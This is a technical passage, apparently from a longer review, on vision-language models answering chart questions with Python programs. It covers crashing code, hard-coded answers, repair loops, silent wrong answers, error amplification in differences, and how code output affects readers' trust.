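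Recent research agents work this way, although they weren't built specifically for charts. *EviRover* (2026) describes an agent with a tool that crops and enlarges part of an image and a Python tool for calculations, coordinate conversion and image analysis. Later code can use every crop. In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026), the agent's instructions recommend a separate zoom tool for simple cropping, because it is faster and easier than Python, and require Python for any nontrivial arithmetic.

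Passing positions between a model and its code adds a source of error. *EviRover* numbers positions from 0 to 1,000 whatever the size of the image. If the wind chart is 600 pixels high, the model would give the top of the 2024 bar as 180, and the program has to convert that to row 108. Cropping and enlarging the image change the numbers again. Suppose the model crops the image from row 90 downwards and enlarges the crop fourfold. The bar's top is now at row 72 of the enlarged crop, and its row in the original is 90 + 72/4 = 108. A program that used 72 directly would return 58 TWh.

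Drawing on the chart is a simpler aid. The chart instructions in *OpenVisTool* (2026) recommend cropping small tick labels and drawing a guide line when reading a value off an axis, so that the model doesn't match the top of a bar with the wrong tick. The model still has to estimate where the line falls between two ticks, but the line makes this easier.

The benefit of a built-in Python tool is harder to measure. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports 88.7% for GPT-5.2 Thinking on CharXiv's reasoning questions and 80.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, but both models had Python, so the 8.4-point gap reflects the change of model. Weaker models have been tested with and without tools, and the results suggest modest gains from general tools. For example, cropping and zooming added 2.5 points to GPT-4o's loop, and CharTool's code and cropping added roughly five points on CharXiv.

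CharXiv is also a poor test of measurement. Kaur and colleagues left it out of their evaluation because it lacks questions that need precise numbers. Surge AI's Chartography has many unlabelled values, so it is closer to the problem that measuring code is meant to solve.

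## Programs that crash or compute nothing

An execution failure happens when a program crashes, times out or returns no usable answer. Whoever runs the code can see this failure, unlike a misread bar. Other programs run without error but compute nothing, because the model has worked out the answer itself and written it into the code.

### How programs fail to run

The examples below use the invented wind chart, with its four values stored by year in `wind`.

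| Failure | Code | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | `print((40 + 44) / 2` | A closing bracket is missing, so Python runs nothing |
| Undefined name | `print(np.mean([40, 44]))` | The program never imported NumPy under the name `np` |
| Index error | `print([40, 44, 48, 52][4])` | Python counts positions from 0, so the last one is 3 |
| Type error | `print("1,200" - 950)` | Python can't subtract a number from a piece of text |
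| Timeout | `while year <= 2024: total += wind[year]` | `year` never changes, so the loop runs until a time limit stops it |
| No value returned | `answer = 52 - 48` | The surrounding software looks for `Answer`, with a capital, and finds nothing |
| Wrong form | `print(sum(wind.values()) / 4)` | The question is multiple-choice, so 46.0 is no use without a letter |

Type errors are a particular hazard with charts because printed labels contain commas, currency signs and percent signs. A model that copies a label as the string `"1,200"` has read the chart correctly, but the program crashes when it tries to sum the values. Leaving out the quotation marks is worse because the program runs and gives a wrong answer without an error message. Python parses `[1,200, 950]` as three numbers, 1, 200 and 950, which sum to 1,151 instead of 2,150.

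Python checks the syntax of the whole program before it runs any of it, but it finds other errors only when it reaches the faulty line. A program can therefore print an intermediate result and then crash, and software that doesn't check for the crash might treat that result as the answer.

How often code crashes depends heavily on the model. *From Charts to Code* (2025) tested models on writing plotting code for charts. In one task, 97.5% of Gemini 3 Pro's code ran, compared with 97.1% for GPT-5.2 and 36.4% for DeepSeek-VL-7B, an older open model. These rates are only a rough guide to chart question answering, because writing plotting code is a different task. Code that runs can still get the data wrong. In the same results, one version of the open model LLaVA-OneVision wrote code that ran 82.5% of the time but scored 2.5 out of 100 on the data part of the benchmark, compared with 59.8 for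 GPT-5.2.

### Answers typed into the code

A program for the wind chart's average could look like this:

```python
# 2021 is 40, 2022 is 44, 2023 is 48 and 2024 is 52
# The total is 182, so the average is 45.5
answer = 45.5
```

The correct total is 184 and the correct average is 46, but Python skips comments, so it never does the sum. The program is a chain of thought written as code, and its arithmetic can go wrong in the same way as any that a model writes out itself. The answer is hard-coded, meaning that the program contains it as a finished value. In `answer = 52 - 48`, by contrast, the model has typed in two values that it read from the chart, but Python still does the subtraction. For a plain look-up, such as the output in 2023, a program with typed-in values can only state the answer, as in `answer = 48`, so running it adds nothing.

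Codex did this with some of DePlot's tables in 2022, and Chen and colleagues saw models reason in comments the same year. *Once Upon an Input* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) measured how common it is. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote a program for each question in 30 sets, most of them hard reasoning problems in text. A separate prompt identified the algorithmic questions, which a real program could solve. More than half of the programs for these questions had a hard-coded answer, another 11.5% returned the wrong type of value, and 6.3% had syntax errors.

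Two of their examples involve pictures of simple coloured objects. One question asks how many large things are in front of one object and behind another. The program sets two counts to 0, describes the picture in comments, resets the counts to 2 and 1, and adds them to get 3. The correct answer is 1. In the other example, the program tries to find an object's colour by analysing the picture's pixels, but it crashes because the file it opens, `image.png`, doesn't exist. Code that measures charts also needs the image to be available to the interpreter under the name the program uses.

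Their remedy is called per-instance program synthesis, or PIPS, because it builds and refines a separate program for each question. The model first writes down the facts it needs as structured data. It then writes a function that takes this data as input. For the wind chart's average, the result could be:

```python
symbols = {"output": {2021: 40, 2022: 44, 2023: 48, 2024: 52}}

def solve(symbols):
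    values = symbols["output"].values()
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

Keeping the data separate from the calculation makes a hard-coded answer easy to spot, because the function returns the same number, such as 45.5, whatever data it receives. A language model and an interpreter check the code for this and for other faults, such as a missing return value or an answer in the wrong format. If they find one, the model revises the program or the extracted data, up to a set number of rounds.

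On algorithmic questions, this cut hard-coded answers by as much as 75.6%, syntax errors by 86.8% and wrong types by 49.2%. The next table shows how much accuracy rose on the questions where PIPS fixed a fault in the original program.

| Fault in the original program | Questions fixed | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 200 | 20.0 |
| Wrong type of answer | 297 | 16.8 |
| Unfinished code | 194 | 7.2 |
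| Hard-coded answer | 1,138 | 5.2 |

A program with a syntax error always scores zero, so repairing it can only help. Some hard-coded answers were already right, which probably explains why fixing them gave only a small gain per question. But there were so many of them that the fixes produced a net gain of about 59 correct answers, compared with about 40 from fixing syntax errors.

Programs that do real computation can still give wrong answers. On a task about matching brackets, PIPS raised the share of Gemini's programs that did some real computation from 1.9% to 90.0%, but accuracy fell from 8.1% to 5.0%. With GPT-4.1 mini, PIPS raised accuracy from 17.5% to 50.6%. On questions that don't suit code, pushing for real programs lowered scores. PIPS therefore first has the model rate how well code would suit the question, and uses a chain of thought if the ratings are low. When only one of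 the two methods would have given the right answer, PIPS chose it 65.3% of the time with Gemini.

None of the 30 sets consists of charts. The closest is CLEVR, the source of the two examples above. On CLEVR, Gemini scored 61.9% with ordinary programs, 68.8% with PIPS and 63.7% with a chain of thought, but GPT-4.1 mini did best with a chain of thought.

### How programs did on ChartQAPro

ChartQAPro is the broadest test of programs on charts. Masry and colleagues built it from 1,341 charts, a third of them dashboards or infographics, and 1,948 questions. The charts come from 99 websites according to the published version of the paper, and 157 according to another version. The researchers wrote sample questions, had GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude generate more, and removed or rewrote those that were too easy or unclear. A second person then answered the questions and initially agreed with the first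 on only 66.17% of them. The two settled the rest by discussion. Some questions deliberately have no answer in the chart, and the correct response to these is "unanswerable".

They tested 21 models with all three styles of answer. For comparison, a graduate student answered 50 questions of each type and scored 85.02%.

Most of the small models did much worse when they had to write code. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy roughly halved when it wrote programs instead of a chain of thought. The 2-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 dropped from 13.46% to 2.10%, and even TinyChart, which was trained to write programs, did better with direct answers. Only three of the 17 open models did better with programs than with direct answers. One of these, Llama 3.2 Vision, had a very low direct score because it often ignored the instruction to answer without explanation.

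Masry and colleagues read 150 answers and report that many programs from open models didn't run, but they don't give a count. The scores by question type support this. TinyChart got none of the 244 fact-checking questions right when it wrote programs, but 33.19% right when it answered directly. These questions have true-or-false answers, so guessing would get many right, and a score of zero suggests that almost none of its programs returned a usable answer.

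One answer from SmolVLM, another small model, shows how near a miss can be. The question asks how much three companies together contributed to a rise in the Dow Jones share index, and the correct answer is 336.3. Masry and colleagues prompted the model for a program, and it replied with two lines:

```python
125.9 + 125.9 + 73.6
Answer: 305.4
```

Python happens to accept this. It calculates the sum on the first line without storing it, treats the second line as a note about a variable's type, and prints nothing. The sum is 325.4, which is within 5% of the correct answer, but the model's own total, 305.4, is not. If the program had printed the sum, the answer would have counted as right, even though at least one of the values was wrong.

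The four commercial models also scored lower with programs than with a chain of thought, but their code was probably not the main reason. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost by switching from a chain of thought to a program.

| Question type | Questions | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid | 1,081 | +1.8 | +3.2 | −0.3 | −7.0 |
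| Conversational | 311 | +4.7 | +0.8 | +2.5 | +2.3 |
| Fact-checking | 244 | −12.7 | −5.7 | −10.8 | −13.1 |
| Multiple-choice | 214 | −18.7 | −28.5 | −12.2 | −23.8 |
| Hypothetical | 98 | +13.6 | +7.8 | +5.0 | +0.8 |
| All | 1,948 | −1.2 | −1.6 | −2.2 | −7.8 |

The largest losses are on multiple-choice questions, followed by fact-checking. On multiple-choice questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.20% with programs and 78.03% with a chain of thought. Without these two types, programs would have been ahead of a chain of thought by about three points for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash and by less than one point for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For Claude, programs would still have been 4.6 points behind because of the loss on factoid questions, the ordinary kind that makes up more than half of the test.

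The prompt probably explains much of this. It told the models to "return a python code only without any additional text", so they could reason only in comments. A multiple-choice question often needs little calculation, and the shortest program that follows the instructions is something like `print("b")`, which is a direct answer inside a `print` command. The multiple-choice scores mostly fit this explanation. Claude got 54.20% with programs and 51.40% with direct answers, GPT-4o got 42.99% and 46.72%, and Qwen2-VL-7B got 44.85% both ways. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the exception and did far worse with programs.

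The comparison is therefore partly between reasoning and not reasoning. A prompt that let the models think in words before writing code would have been a fairer test of what running a program adds. Even without that step, programs did better on hypothetical questions, which suggests that the calculation helped there.

### Newer scores on the benchmark

Small models have improved a great deal on ChartQAPro since 2025, mostly by reasoning in words. *Vero* (Sarch, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained small open models with reinforcement learning on 600,000 varied visual questions. Its best model, with 9 billion parameters, scored 71.2%, up from 66.1% for the Qwen3.5 model it was trained from. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano scored 56.0%, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best result in 2025.

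Writing out steps can hurt very small models. In *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2026), the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 25.7% with direct answers and 12.0% with a chain of thought. After training that rewarded the right chart type, data table and reasoning as well as the right answer, it scored 28.6% with written steps. ChartGemma, a chart model that writes Python programs, scored 10.9%. So the lower scores that Masry and colleagues found with programs may come partly from asking small models for long answers, with or without code.

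ChartGemma is the only one of these models that answers with programs. The newer scores show how much chart reading has improved, but not whether programs would help the models that now score highest.

### Repair and fallback

An execution failure produces information that a model can use. When a Python program crashes, the error message usually names the type of error and the line where it happened. A repair loop passes this back to the model:

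1. The interpreter runs the program and records any error message.
2. The model receives the chart, the question, the program and the message, and writes a new version.
3. The loop ends when a version runs, or after a set number of attempts.

With $e_i$ for the error message from program $p_i$, the next version is

$$p_{i+1} = g(c, q, p_i, e_i).$$

A simpler approach is to discard the program and generate another until one runs. Stein and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on 23 sets of reasoning problems in text. Retrying raised the harmonic mean of the scores, an average that a few very low scores pull down sharply, only from 0.095 to 0.098. PIPS, which also rejects programs that run but have other faults, reached 0.171. It cost about a fifth of a cent per question, roughly four times as much as a single program.

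Retrying can achieve only so much because it leaves a program that runs alone, even if its answer is wrong. Suppose each attempt runs with chance $x$, a program that runs is right with chance $a$, and the system gives a direct answer, right with chance $d$, if all $k$ attempts fail. If the attempts are independent, then

$$P(\text{right}) = \left(1 - (1-x)^k\right)a + (1-x)^k\,d.$$

With invented values of 0.7 for $x$, 0.6 for $a$ and 0.4 for $d$, a single attempt with no fallback is right 42% of the time. Adding the fallback raises this to 54%. Three attempts and the fallback give about 59.5%, and further attempts can't raise it past 60%, the value of $a$. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but in practice a question that causes one attempt to fail is likely to cause the next to fail too. An error message helps by showing what went wrong.

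Repair can even turn a visible failure into a hidden one. Suppose a model reads the wind chart correctly but writes the years as text when it looks them up:

```python
wind = {2021: 40, 2022: 44, 2023: 48, 2024: 52}
print(wind["2024"] - wind["2023"])
```

Python stops with `KeyError: '2024'`, which means that the dictionary has no such entry. The right repair is to remove the quotation marks, and the program then prints 4. But the model could also write this:

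```python
print(wind.get("2024", 0) - wind.get("2023", 0))
```

The `get` function returns 0 when an entry is missing, so the program prints 0. The loop ends because there is no longer an error message, but the answer is wrong. Even the right repair wouldn't help if the model had misread one of the bars, because error messages describe problems in the code, not mistakes in reading the chart or understanding the question.

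Falling back on a direct answer takes only a few more tokens and guarantees that every question gets some answer. TinyChart does this after a syntax error, and ChartAgent does it after several failed attempts to measure. Both fall back only after a visible failure, such as a crash or a negative bar height, so the program that prints 0 would not trigger either fallback.

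## Programs that run and give a wrong answer

A silent error occurs when a program runs to the end and returns a plausible but wrong answer, so no repair loop or fallback starts. Of the four conditions, $X$ and $F$ hold but $R$ or $Q$ fails, so the program contains wrong values, wrong logic or both.

Silent errors occur even when a program reads nothing from a picture. In *CausalVerify* (2026), seven models each wrote code for 100 statistical analyses that estimate how much one thing affects another. Of the 700 attempts, 426 produced a program that ran, and 66 of those programs gave a wrong result. Fifteen of the 66 never reported the effect, which a user would notice, so at most 51 errors were silent, or 12% of the programs that ran. When code from Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet or Gemini ran, it was right at least 93% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4o.

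### Wrong values

Suppose the wind chart also has a solar bar beside each wind bar, at 20 TWh for 2023 and 26 TWh for 2024. The question is how much wind output grew between those two years.

```python
wind_2023 = 20
wind_2024 = 26
print(wind_2024 - wind_2023)  # 6
```

The right answer is 4. The model has copied the values of the solar bars into variables with "wind" in their names, which makes the mistake harder to spot. Misreading the 2023 wind bar as 46 would produce the same output.

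A model can also read the number correctly but overlook its scale. A terawatt-hour is a thousand gigawatt-hours (GWh), so the same bars could have an axis labelled "thousand GWh". The question might then be what percentage of the country's electricity came from wind in 2024, if its total use was 400,000 GWh.

```python
wind_2024 = 52
total_2024 = 400000
print(100 * wind_2024 / total_2024)  # 0.013
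```

The correct answer is 13%. Overlooking the word "thousand" does not change a percentage when both numbers come from the same axis, because the growth from 48 to 52 is 8.3% in any unit. Models also make the opposite mistake, as when ChartAgent scaled up a reading that needed no scaling.

### Wrong logic

Suppose a chart shows that wind supplied 10% of the country's electricity in 2021 and 13% in 2024, and the question is by how many percentage points wind's share rose.

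```python
share_2021 = 10
share_2024 = 13
print((share_2024 - share_2021) / share_2021 * 100)  # 30.0
```

The share rose by 3 percentage points. The program has calculated the percentage change, which is the answer to a different question.

A program can also leave out a group. If the chart of wind and solar output also shows hydropower, at 9 TWh in 2024, total renewable output that year is 52 + 26 + 9 = 87 TWh. A program that adds only wind and solar returns 78. A wrong denominator is harder to notice because the result is often close to the right one. Wind output grew by 4 TWh from 2023 to 2024, which is 8.3% of the 2023 figure. A program that divides by the 2024 figure returns 7.7%, just outside the 5% margin.

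It isn't always clear whether an error comes from misreading the chart or from faulty logic. If a program omits hydropower, the model may have overlooked the bars, or it may not have counted hydropower as renewable, and the code looks the same either way. Researchers have to judge the cause in such cases, so small differences in how many errors they assign to each category don't mean much.

### Ambiguous questions

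Some questions have more than one reasonable reading. "How much did output grow from 2021 to 2024?" could ask for terawatt-hours or for a percentage:

```python
print(wind[2024] - wind[2021])                     # 12
print((wind[2024] - wind[2021]) / wind[2021] * 100)  # 30.0
```

Both lines of code run, and each is correct under one reading of the question, but the chart doesn't show which reading the person intended. A benchmark usually has one reference answer, so an answer based on the other reading is scored as wrong.

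Letting the model ask for clarification solves only part of the problem. *Asking but Missing* (2026) tested twelve models that could ask questions about a data request before writing a program. Getting answers improved every model's accuracy at every level of difficulty. But in the four models examined more closely, between 38.6% and 72.2% of the remaining failures came from a decision the model had never asked about. For example, a model that doesn't notice the two meanings of "grow" picks one without mentioning it.

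### How small misreadings grow

We can work out how much imprecise readings affect the result of each kind of calculation. Suppose the model reads each true value $x_i$ as $\hat{x}_i = x_i(1 + e_i)$, where the error $e_i$ is between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, so the reading of each bar is at most 2% off.

For a sum of positive values, the error is at most

$$\left|\sum_i \hat{x}_i - \sum_i x_i\right| = \left|\sum_i e_i x_i\right| \le \varepsilon \sum_i x_i.$$

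The total therefore stays within 2% too, and so does the average, which is the total divided by a fixed number. For a ratio, the worst case is a numerator 2% too high over a denominator 2% too low, which makes the result about 4% too high ($1.02/0.98 \approx 1.041$).

Subtraction is much less forgiving. If the model reads the 2024 bar 2% too high and the 2023 bar 2% too low, it gets $53.04 - 47.04 = 6.00$ instead of 4. In general, the relative error of a difference $a - b$ between positive values can reach

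$$\varepsilon\,\frac{a + b}{|a - b|},$$

which here is $0.02 \times 100/4 = 0.5$, or 50%. The two errors add up to 2 TWh, and this is small next to either bar but large next to the gap between them. A percentage change has the same weakness because it contains a subtraction. Output rose by 10% from 2021 to 2022, but readings of 39.2 and 44.88 give 14.5%.

| Question about the wind chart | Right answer | Possible answers | Largest error |
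|---|---|---|---|
| Total of the four years | 184 | 180.3 to 187.7 | 2% |
| Average | 46 | 45.1 to 46.9 | 2% |
| 2024 output divided by 2023 output | 1.083 | 1.041 to 1.128 | 4% |
| Growth from 2023 to 2024 in TWh | 4 | 2.0 to 6.0 | 50% |
| Growth from 2021 to 2022 in per cent | 10 | 5.7 to 14.5 | 45% |
| Number of years above 47.5 TWh | 2 | 1 or 2 | 50% |
| Total output of the years above 47.5 TWh | 100 | 51 to 102 | 49% |

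The last two rows involve a cut-off. If the model reads the 2023 bar as 47.04, the program leaves that year out of the count and its output out of the total. Small misreadings can also change which year has the highest value. Errors of up to 2% can't do this in the wind chart, because 52 is far enough above 48, but if the 2023 bar were 50, the model could read it as 51.0 and the 2024 bar as 50.96. The program would then name the wrong year, although the highest value it returned would still be within 2% of the correct one.

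These are worst cases, but the difference is usually wrong in typical cases too. If each reading is equally likely to fall anywhere within 2% of the true value and the errors are independent, the difference between 2024 and 2023 lands within the 5% margin of relaxed accuracy only about 19% of the time, while the average always does. An error of 2% is also optimistic, since He and colleagues measured an average error of 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Misreading the two bars by that much in opposite directions would turn a difference of 4 into 11.2.

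An error shared by all the bars has a different effect. If the model misjudges the axis so that every bar comes out 2% too high, the difference between the last two is 4.08 instead of 4, which is also 2% too high, and their ratio is exactly right. Misreading where the axis starts does more damage. *Enhancing Scientific Visual Question Answering through Multimodal Reasoning and Ensemble Modeling* (2025) lists this among its models' errors, along with comparisons between panels that have different scales. Suppose the wind chart's axis starts at 30 and the model treats the bottom of the chart as zero, so it reads the bars as 10, 14, 18 and 22. The difference between the last two is still 4, but the average of all four is 16 instead of 46, and the growth from 2023 to 2024 is 22% instead of 8.3%.

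*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that each step in multi-step reasoning can shrink or amplify an earlier error, and that later steps can be coherent while the result is wrong. A program's arithmetic is exact, but its formula determines how much a misread value is amplified. Exact arithmetic gives good answers for totals, averages and most ratios, but it does little to prevent errors in differences and percentage changes between close values, rankings with near ties, and counts or totals that depend on a cut-off.

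### Whether values or logic go wrong more often

In 2022, Chen and colleagues read 198 answers from Codex's programs that had been marked wrong on numerical questions from TAT-QA, a set of financial questions about tables and text. They found only wrong values in 47%, only wrong logic in 33% and both in 15%, and thought the remaining 5% were right. With text as input, the wrong values were mostly numbers taken from the wrong place, and with a chart the model can also misread the number.

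In the more recent *Seeing vs. Counting*, Liu (2026) gave Gemini models diagrams of dots joined by lines in a grid and asked, for example, how many routes lead from one corner to the opposite one. On 392 questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash got 63% right with a chain of thought and 93% right when it wrote a program containing the structure it had seen. In 115 of its 144 wrong answers without code, it had read the diagram perfectly and then miscounted.

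On larger grids, the model failed at reading the picture. Its programs solved 57 of 60 questions when it was given an exact list of the lines as text, but only 6 when it worked from the picture, or 14 when the prompt told it to write out the lines first. A few misread lines were enough to cause this, because a program that counts routes correctly can still return the wrong number if one line is missing from its input. In 24 of the large drawings, the model missed only 44 of 2,777 lines, but it read just 13 of the drawings without a mistake.

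Error analyses of models that didn't write programs are less one-sided. *DataVista* (2026) covers 120 wrong answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions about videos that present data in charts. The most common errors were misjudging whether the evidence supported a claim (37.5%) and misreading values or text (36.7%). Only one answer (0.8%) was a pure arithmetic error, so an interpreter could have corrected very little directly. *MERIT* (2026) examines 405 errors by Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on tables given as images. Reasoning errors outnumbered perception errors, but they included miscalculations, some of which a program would have avoided.

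| Errors examined | Wrong values or perception | Wrong logic or reasoning | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex programs on text and tables (Chen and colleagues) | 47% | 33% | 15% both, 5% actually right |
| Gemini programs on grid drawings (Liu) | 52% | 9% | 13% both, 26% with no list of lines to check |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro on data videos (*DataVista*) | 47.5% | 42.5% | 10% misunderstood question |
| Qwen3-VL-8B on images of tables (*MERIT*) | 41% | 49% | 10% misunderstood question |

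None of the four covers programs that answer chart questions, but together they suggest that wrong values are a bigger problem than faulty logic when a strong model uses an interpreter for arithmetic. Faulty logic matters more for small models and for questions that call for judgement. Wrong values can enter a calculation through extracted tables. When GPT-5.1 extracted tables from new World Bank charts, Berkane and colleagues attributed 22.8% of the score breakdown to wrong values and 10.1% to extra data points that the charts don't contain. An invented point can change an average or a count without crashing the program.

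*ChartPoint* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that models often write sensible steps for reading a chart but extract the wrong numbers. When asked to mark where on the chart each step referred to, the models ignored the request or marked irrelevant places. The researchers also rescored ChartQA's human-written questions with a 20% margin instead of 5%. As with TinyChart, the accuracy of programs rose little, from 67.84% to 69.84% for ChartGemma and from 78.32% to 82.08% for ChartMoE. Answers more than 20% off don't have to come from gross misreading or faulty logic, because a 2% misreading can make the difference between two values 50% off.

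### Where a reading goes wrong inside the model

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal workings of models to find where they lose a value. Its benchmark, FUGU, has 768 simple scatter plots, each with 1 to 16 points at whole-number coordinates. The 3,968 questions ask for the number of points, the coordinates of one point, the distance between two, the highest or lowest point, or the mean position. Three open models, LLaMA-3.2, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3, had average accuracies between 55% and 69%. All three always counted correctly on plots with one point and never did on plots with 16.

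LLaMA-3.2 and InternVL3 often listed the coordinates and then calculated with them, much as a program with typed-in values does. LLaMA-3.2's coordinates were 91% accurate on the simplest plots and 20% accurate on crowded ones. To separate reading errors from reasoning errors, the researchers put the true coordinates at the start of the model's reasoning. Accuracy rose substantially for LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision but barely changed for InternVL3, which already read the points well. Making the models list their own coordinates first helped much less and sometimes lowered accuracy. No model was perfect even with the true coordinates, so some errors came from later steps.

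The wrong coordinates could come from either part of a vision-language model: the vision encoder, which turns the image into internal numbers, or the language model, which writes the answer from them. Tartaglini and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a point's position from a model's internal numbers. The probes got every position right for all three models when applied to the vision encoder, but did worse when applied to the language model, and much worse for LLaVA-OneVision. The encoder's output therefore contained the positions, but some of that information was lost or became harder to extract when it passed to the language model.

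The paper notes that a successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Still, the result fits well with errors in typed-in values. The language model writes the numbers in the code, so a program can contain a wrong 46 even if the encoder's output distinguished 46 from 48. When code measures pixels instead, the language model doesn't write the measured values.

In one experiment, giving models the true coordinates of plots with 16 to 128 points lowered their accuracy on questions about correlations, clusters, outliers and the type of curve that fitted best. But the models had to work through the coordinates in text. A program could calculate a correlation from the same list, but the experiment didn't test that.

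Training the models on up to 100,000 examples raised InternVL3's score from 67.1% to 85.9%, with similar gains for the other two, but none reached a perfect score. Stronger models read these plots much more accurately, with GPT-5 giving the right coordinates every time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 99.6% of the time. But GPT-5 got only 19.7% of the means right, compared with 81.6% for Gemini. The researchers limited their main models to 1,000 tokens per answer, and the same limit may have cut GPT-5's reasoning short. A program could have computed the mean in a few lines. FUGU's whole-number positions are easier to read than the unlabelled bars of a real chart.

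### Whether exact-looking answers invite trust

If a model misreads the 2023 wind bar as 46 and Python calculates the percentage growth to 2024, the output is 13.043478260869565, while the correct value is about 8.3. The sixteen or so digits make the answer look more precise than the misread value justifies, and there is some evidence that people respond to this apparent precision.

Zhang and Schwarz (2012) found that people had more confidence in an estimate expressed in finer units, such as 365 days instead of one year. The effect disappeared when people doubted that the speaker was being cooperative. Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues found that people take precise numbers as a sign of confidence and trust the source more, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*. *When do you trust AI?* (2021), a paper on consumer behaviour, found that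 precise numbers also led people to rate information from AI more highly. None of these studies used charts or program output, so the effect is plausible but not established for chart answers.

Evidence on code is more direct. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026), people rated the accuracy of ten chatbot statements about visits to an online shop, from −3 (very inaccurate) to 3 (very accurate). Four of the statements were wrong. One group of 30 saw only the statements, and another also saw commented Python code and its output.

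| Average rating | Statement alone | With code and output |
|---|---|---|
| Correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 |
| Wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 |

Seeing the code lowered readers' ratings of wrong statements to neutral, though not to disbelief. Some readers missed the errors entirely, including one who wrote that the facts "mostly matched the code outputs". But two of the four errors were mismatches between the statement and the output, which a reader could find by comparing them, and the other two were filters missing from the code. The data came from a file, so no one had to spot a misread value.

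When a program contains a misread bar value, its comments, code and output all agree with one another, so a reader can find the mistake only by checking the chart. In an earlier experiment by Law and colleagues, in which every statement was correct, adding code raised the average rating from 0.93 to 2.44. Code may well also raise ratings for an answer whose only fault is a wrong number at the top of the program, but this doesn't seem to have been tested directly on chart questions.

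Other research is mixed. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations made people rely more on AI whether or not it was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation made the mistake more obvious. These results are compatible if the effect of an explanation depends on how easily it lets a reader see the error.

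Presenting an explanation in clearly separated steps can help people notice simple mistakes. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in data analyses by a language model. The participants saw plain-language explanations instead of code, along with repeated warnings that the AI often made mistakes. In one task, the model had to find the best price within a range but tried only one price. Five of ten people noticed this when the explanation was in ordinary paragraphs, and eight of nine noticed it when the steps were clearly separated. This was the only flaw for which separating the steps made a substantial difference. Participants also tended to notice explicit mistakes more than omissions, so they could easily miss that a total leaves out hydropower.

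## When a program is the wrong tool for a chart

Some charts lose their meaning when a model turns them into lists of numbers. In *Visual Programmability*, Tang and colleagues studied when this happens. They define visual programmability as the degree to which code can faithfully represent a given chart and question, so it depends on the question as well as the chart.

Annotators labelled examples as high or low so that a model could be trained on this idea. They asked whether a version of the chart in code would keep the information needed to answer the question. They also imagined redrawing the chart with Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, and checked whether the copy would lose anything essential, such as the meaning of a colour gradient. They were instructed not to force a chart into code in doubtful cases.

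### A logarithmic axis and a contour plot

Tang and colleagues give the example of a chart with several lines and a logarithmic axis. They consider counting the lines highly programmable, because the model only has to identify separate objects. For estimating the orange line's value at one point, they expect code to give a confident wrong answer and consider direct reading more reliable.

Values on a logarithmic axis are hard to judge by eye. Between ticks labelled 10 and 100, overestimating a height by a tenth of the gap raises the value by 26%, since $10^{0.1} \approx 1.26$. But a model that answers directly has to judge the same height, so a program with that one value typed in should do no worse. The more likely problem is that the study's code prompt requires the model to redraw the whole chart, so it has to estimate every point on every line to answer a question about one of them. A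 program that measures pixels and interpolates between logarithms would avoid these estimates, so the axis is more of an obstacle to typed-in values than to code in general.

Contour plots are a clearer case. A map of the invented country might show average wind speeds, with lines joining places of equal speed, and a question might ask whether the windiest places form one area or two. A person can tell from the closed loops on the map. To put the map into a table, a model would have to estimate the speed at hundreds of points, most of them between two lines, and a coarse grid could miss a narrow gap between the areas. The model could instead hard-code the answer by writing `areas = 2`.

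Even so, a program that works on the pixels could help. If the map shows the windiest places in one colour, image-processing software can count the separate patches. Other questions are about values, as in Surge AI's example of a structural engineer who uses a contour map to find the wind speed that a building must withstand. The answer depends on where the building lies between two lines, which a program can measure.

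### A model trained only to write code

Tang and colleagues first tested whether writing code could work for every chart. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 4,800 ChartX charts, either to reason in words or to rebuild the chart's data in Python before answering. Some copies learned by imitating worked solutions and others by reinforcement learning. The table shows percentage accuracy on 500 questions from each benchmark, and the ChartQA questions are all human-written.

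| Style and training | ChartX | ChartBench | ChartQA | CharXiv | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, untrained | 59.8 | 51.6 | 80.4 | 38.2 | 58.7 |
| Chain of thought, imitation | 69.8 | 56.2 | 72.0 | 37.2 | 58.8 |
| Chain of thought, reinforcement | 63.0 | 53.0 | 81.6 | 39.4 | 59.3 |
| Code, untrained | 62.6 | 53.4 | 74.8 | 29.8 | 55.2 |
| Code, imitation | 71.6 | 56.8 | 68.2 | 18.4 | 53.8 |
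| Code, reinforcement | 66.6 | 55.8 | 78.0 | 37.0 | 59.4 |

The code specialist trained by imitation scored highest on ChartX (71.6%) and lowest on the scientific charts of CharXiv (18.4%). Tang and colleagues attribute many of the failures to numerical hallucination, in which the model writes down data that the chart doesn't contain and then reasons correctly from it. In one case, the model answered 8 from its invented data when the correct answer was 26. When they ran its plotting code, they got a chart quite unlike the original.

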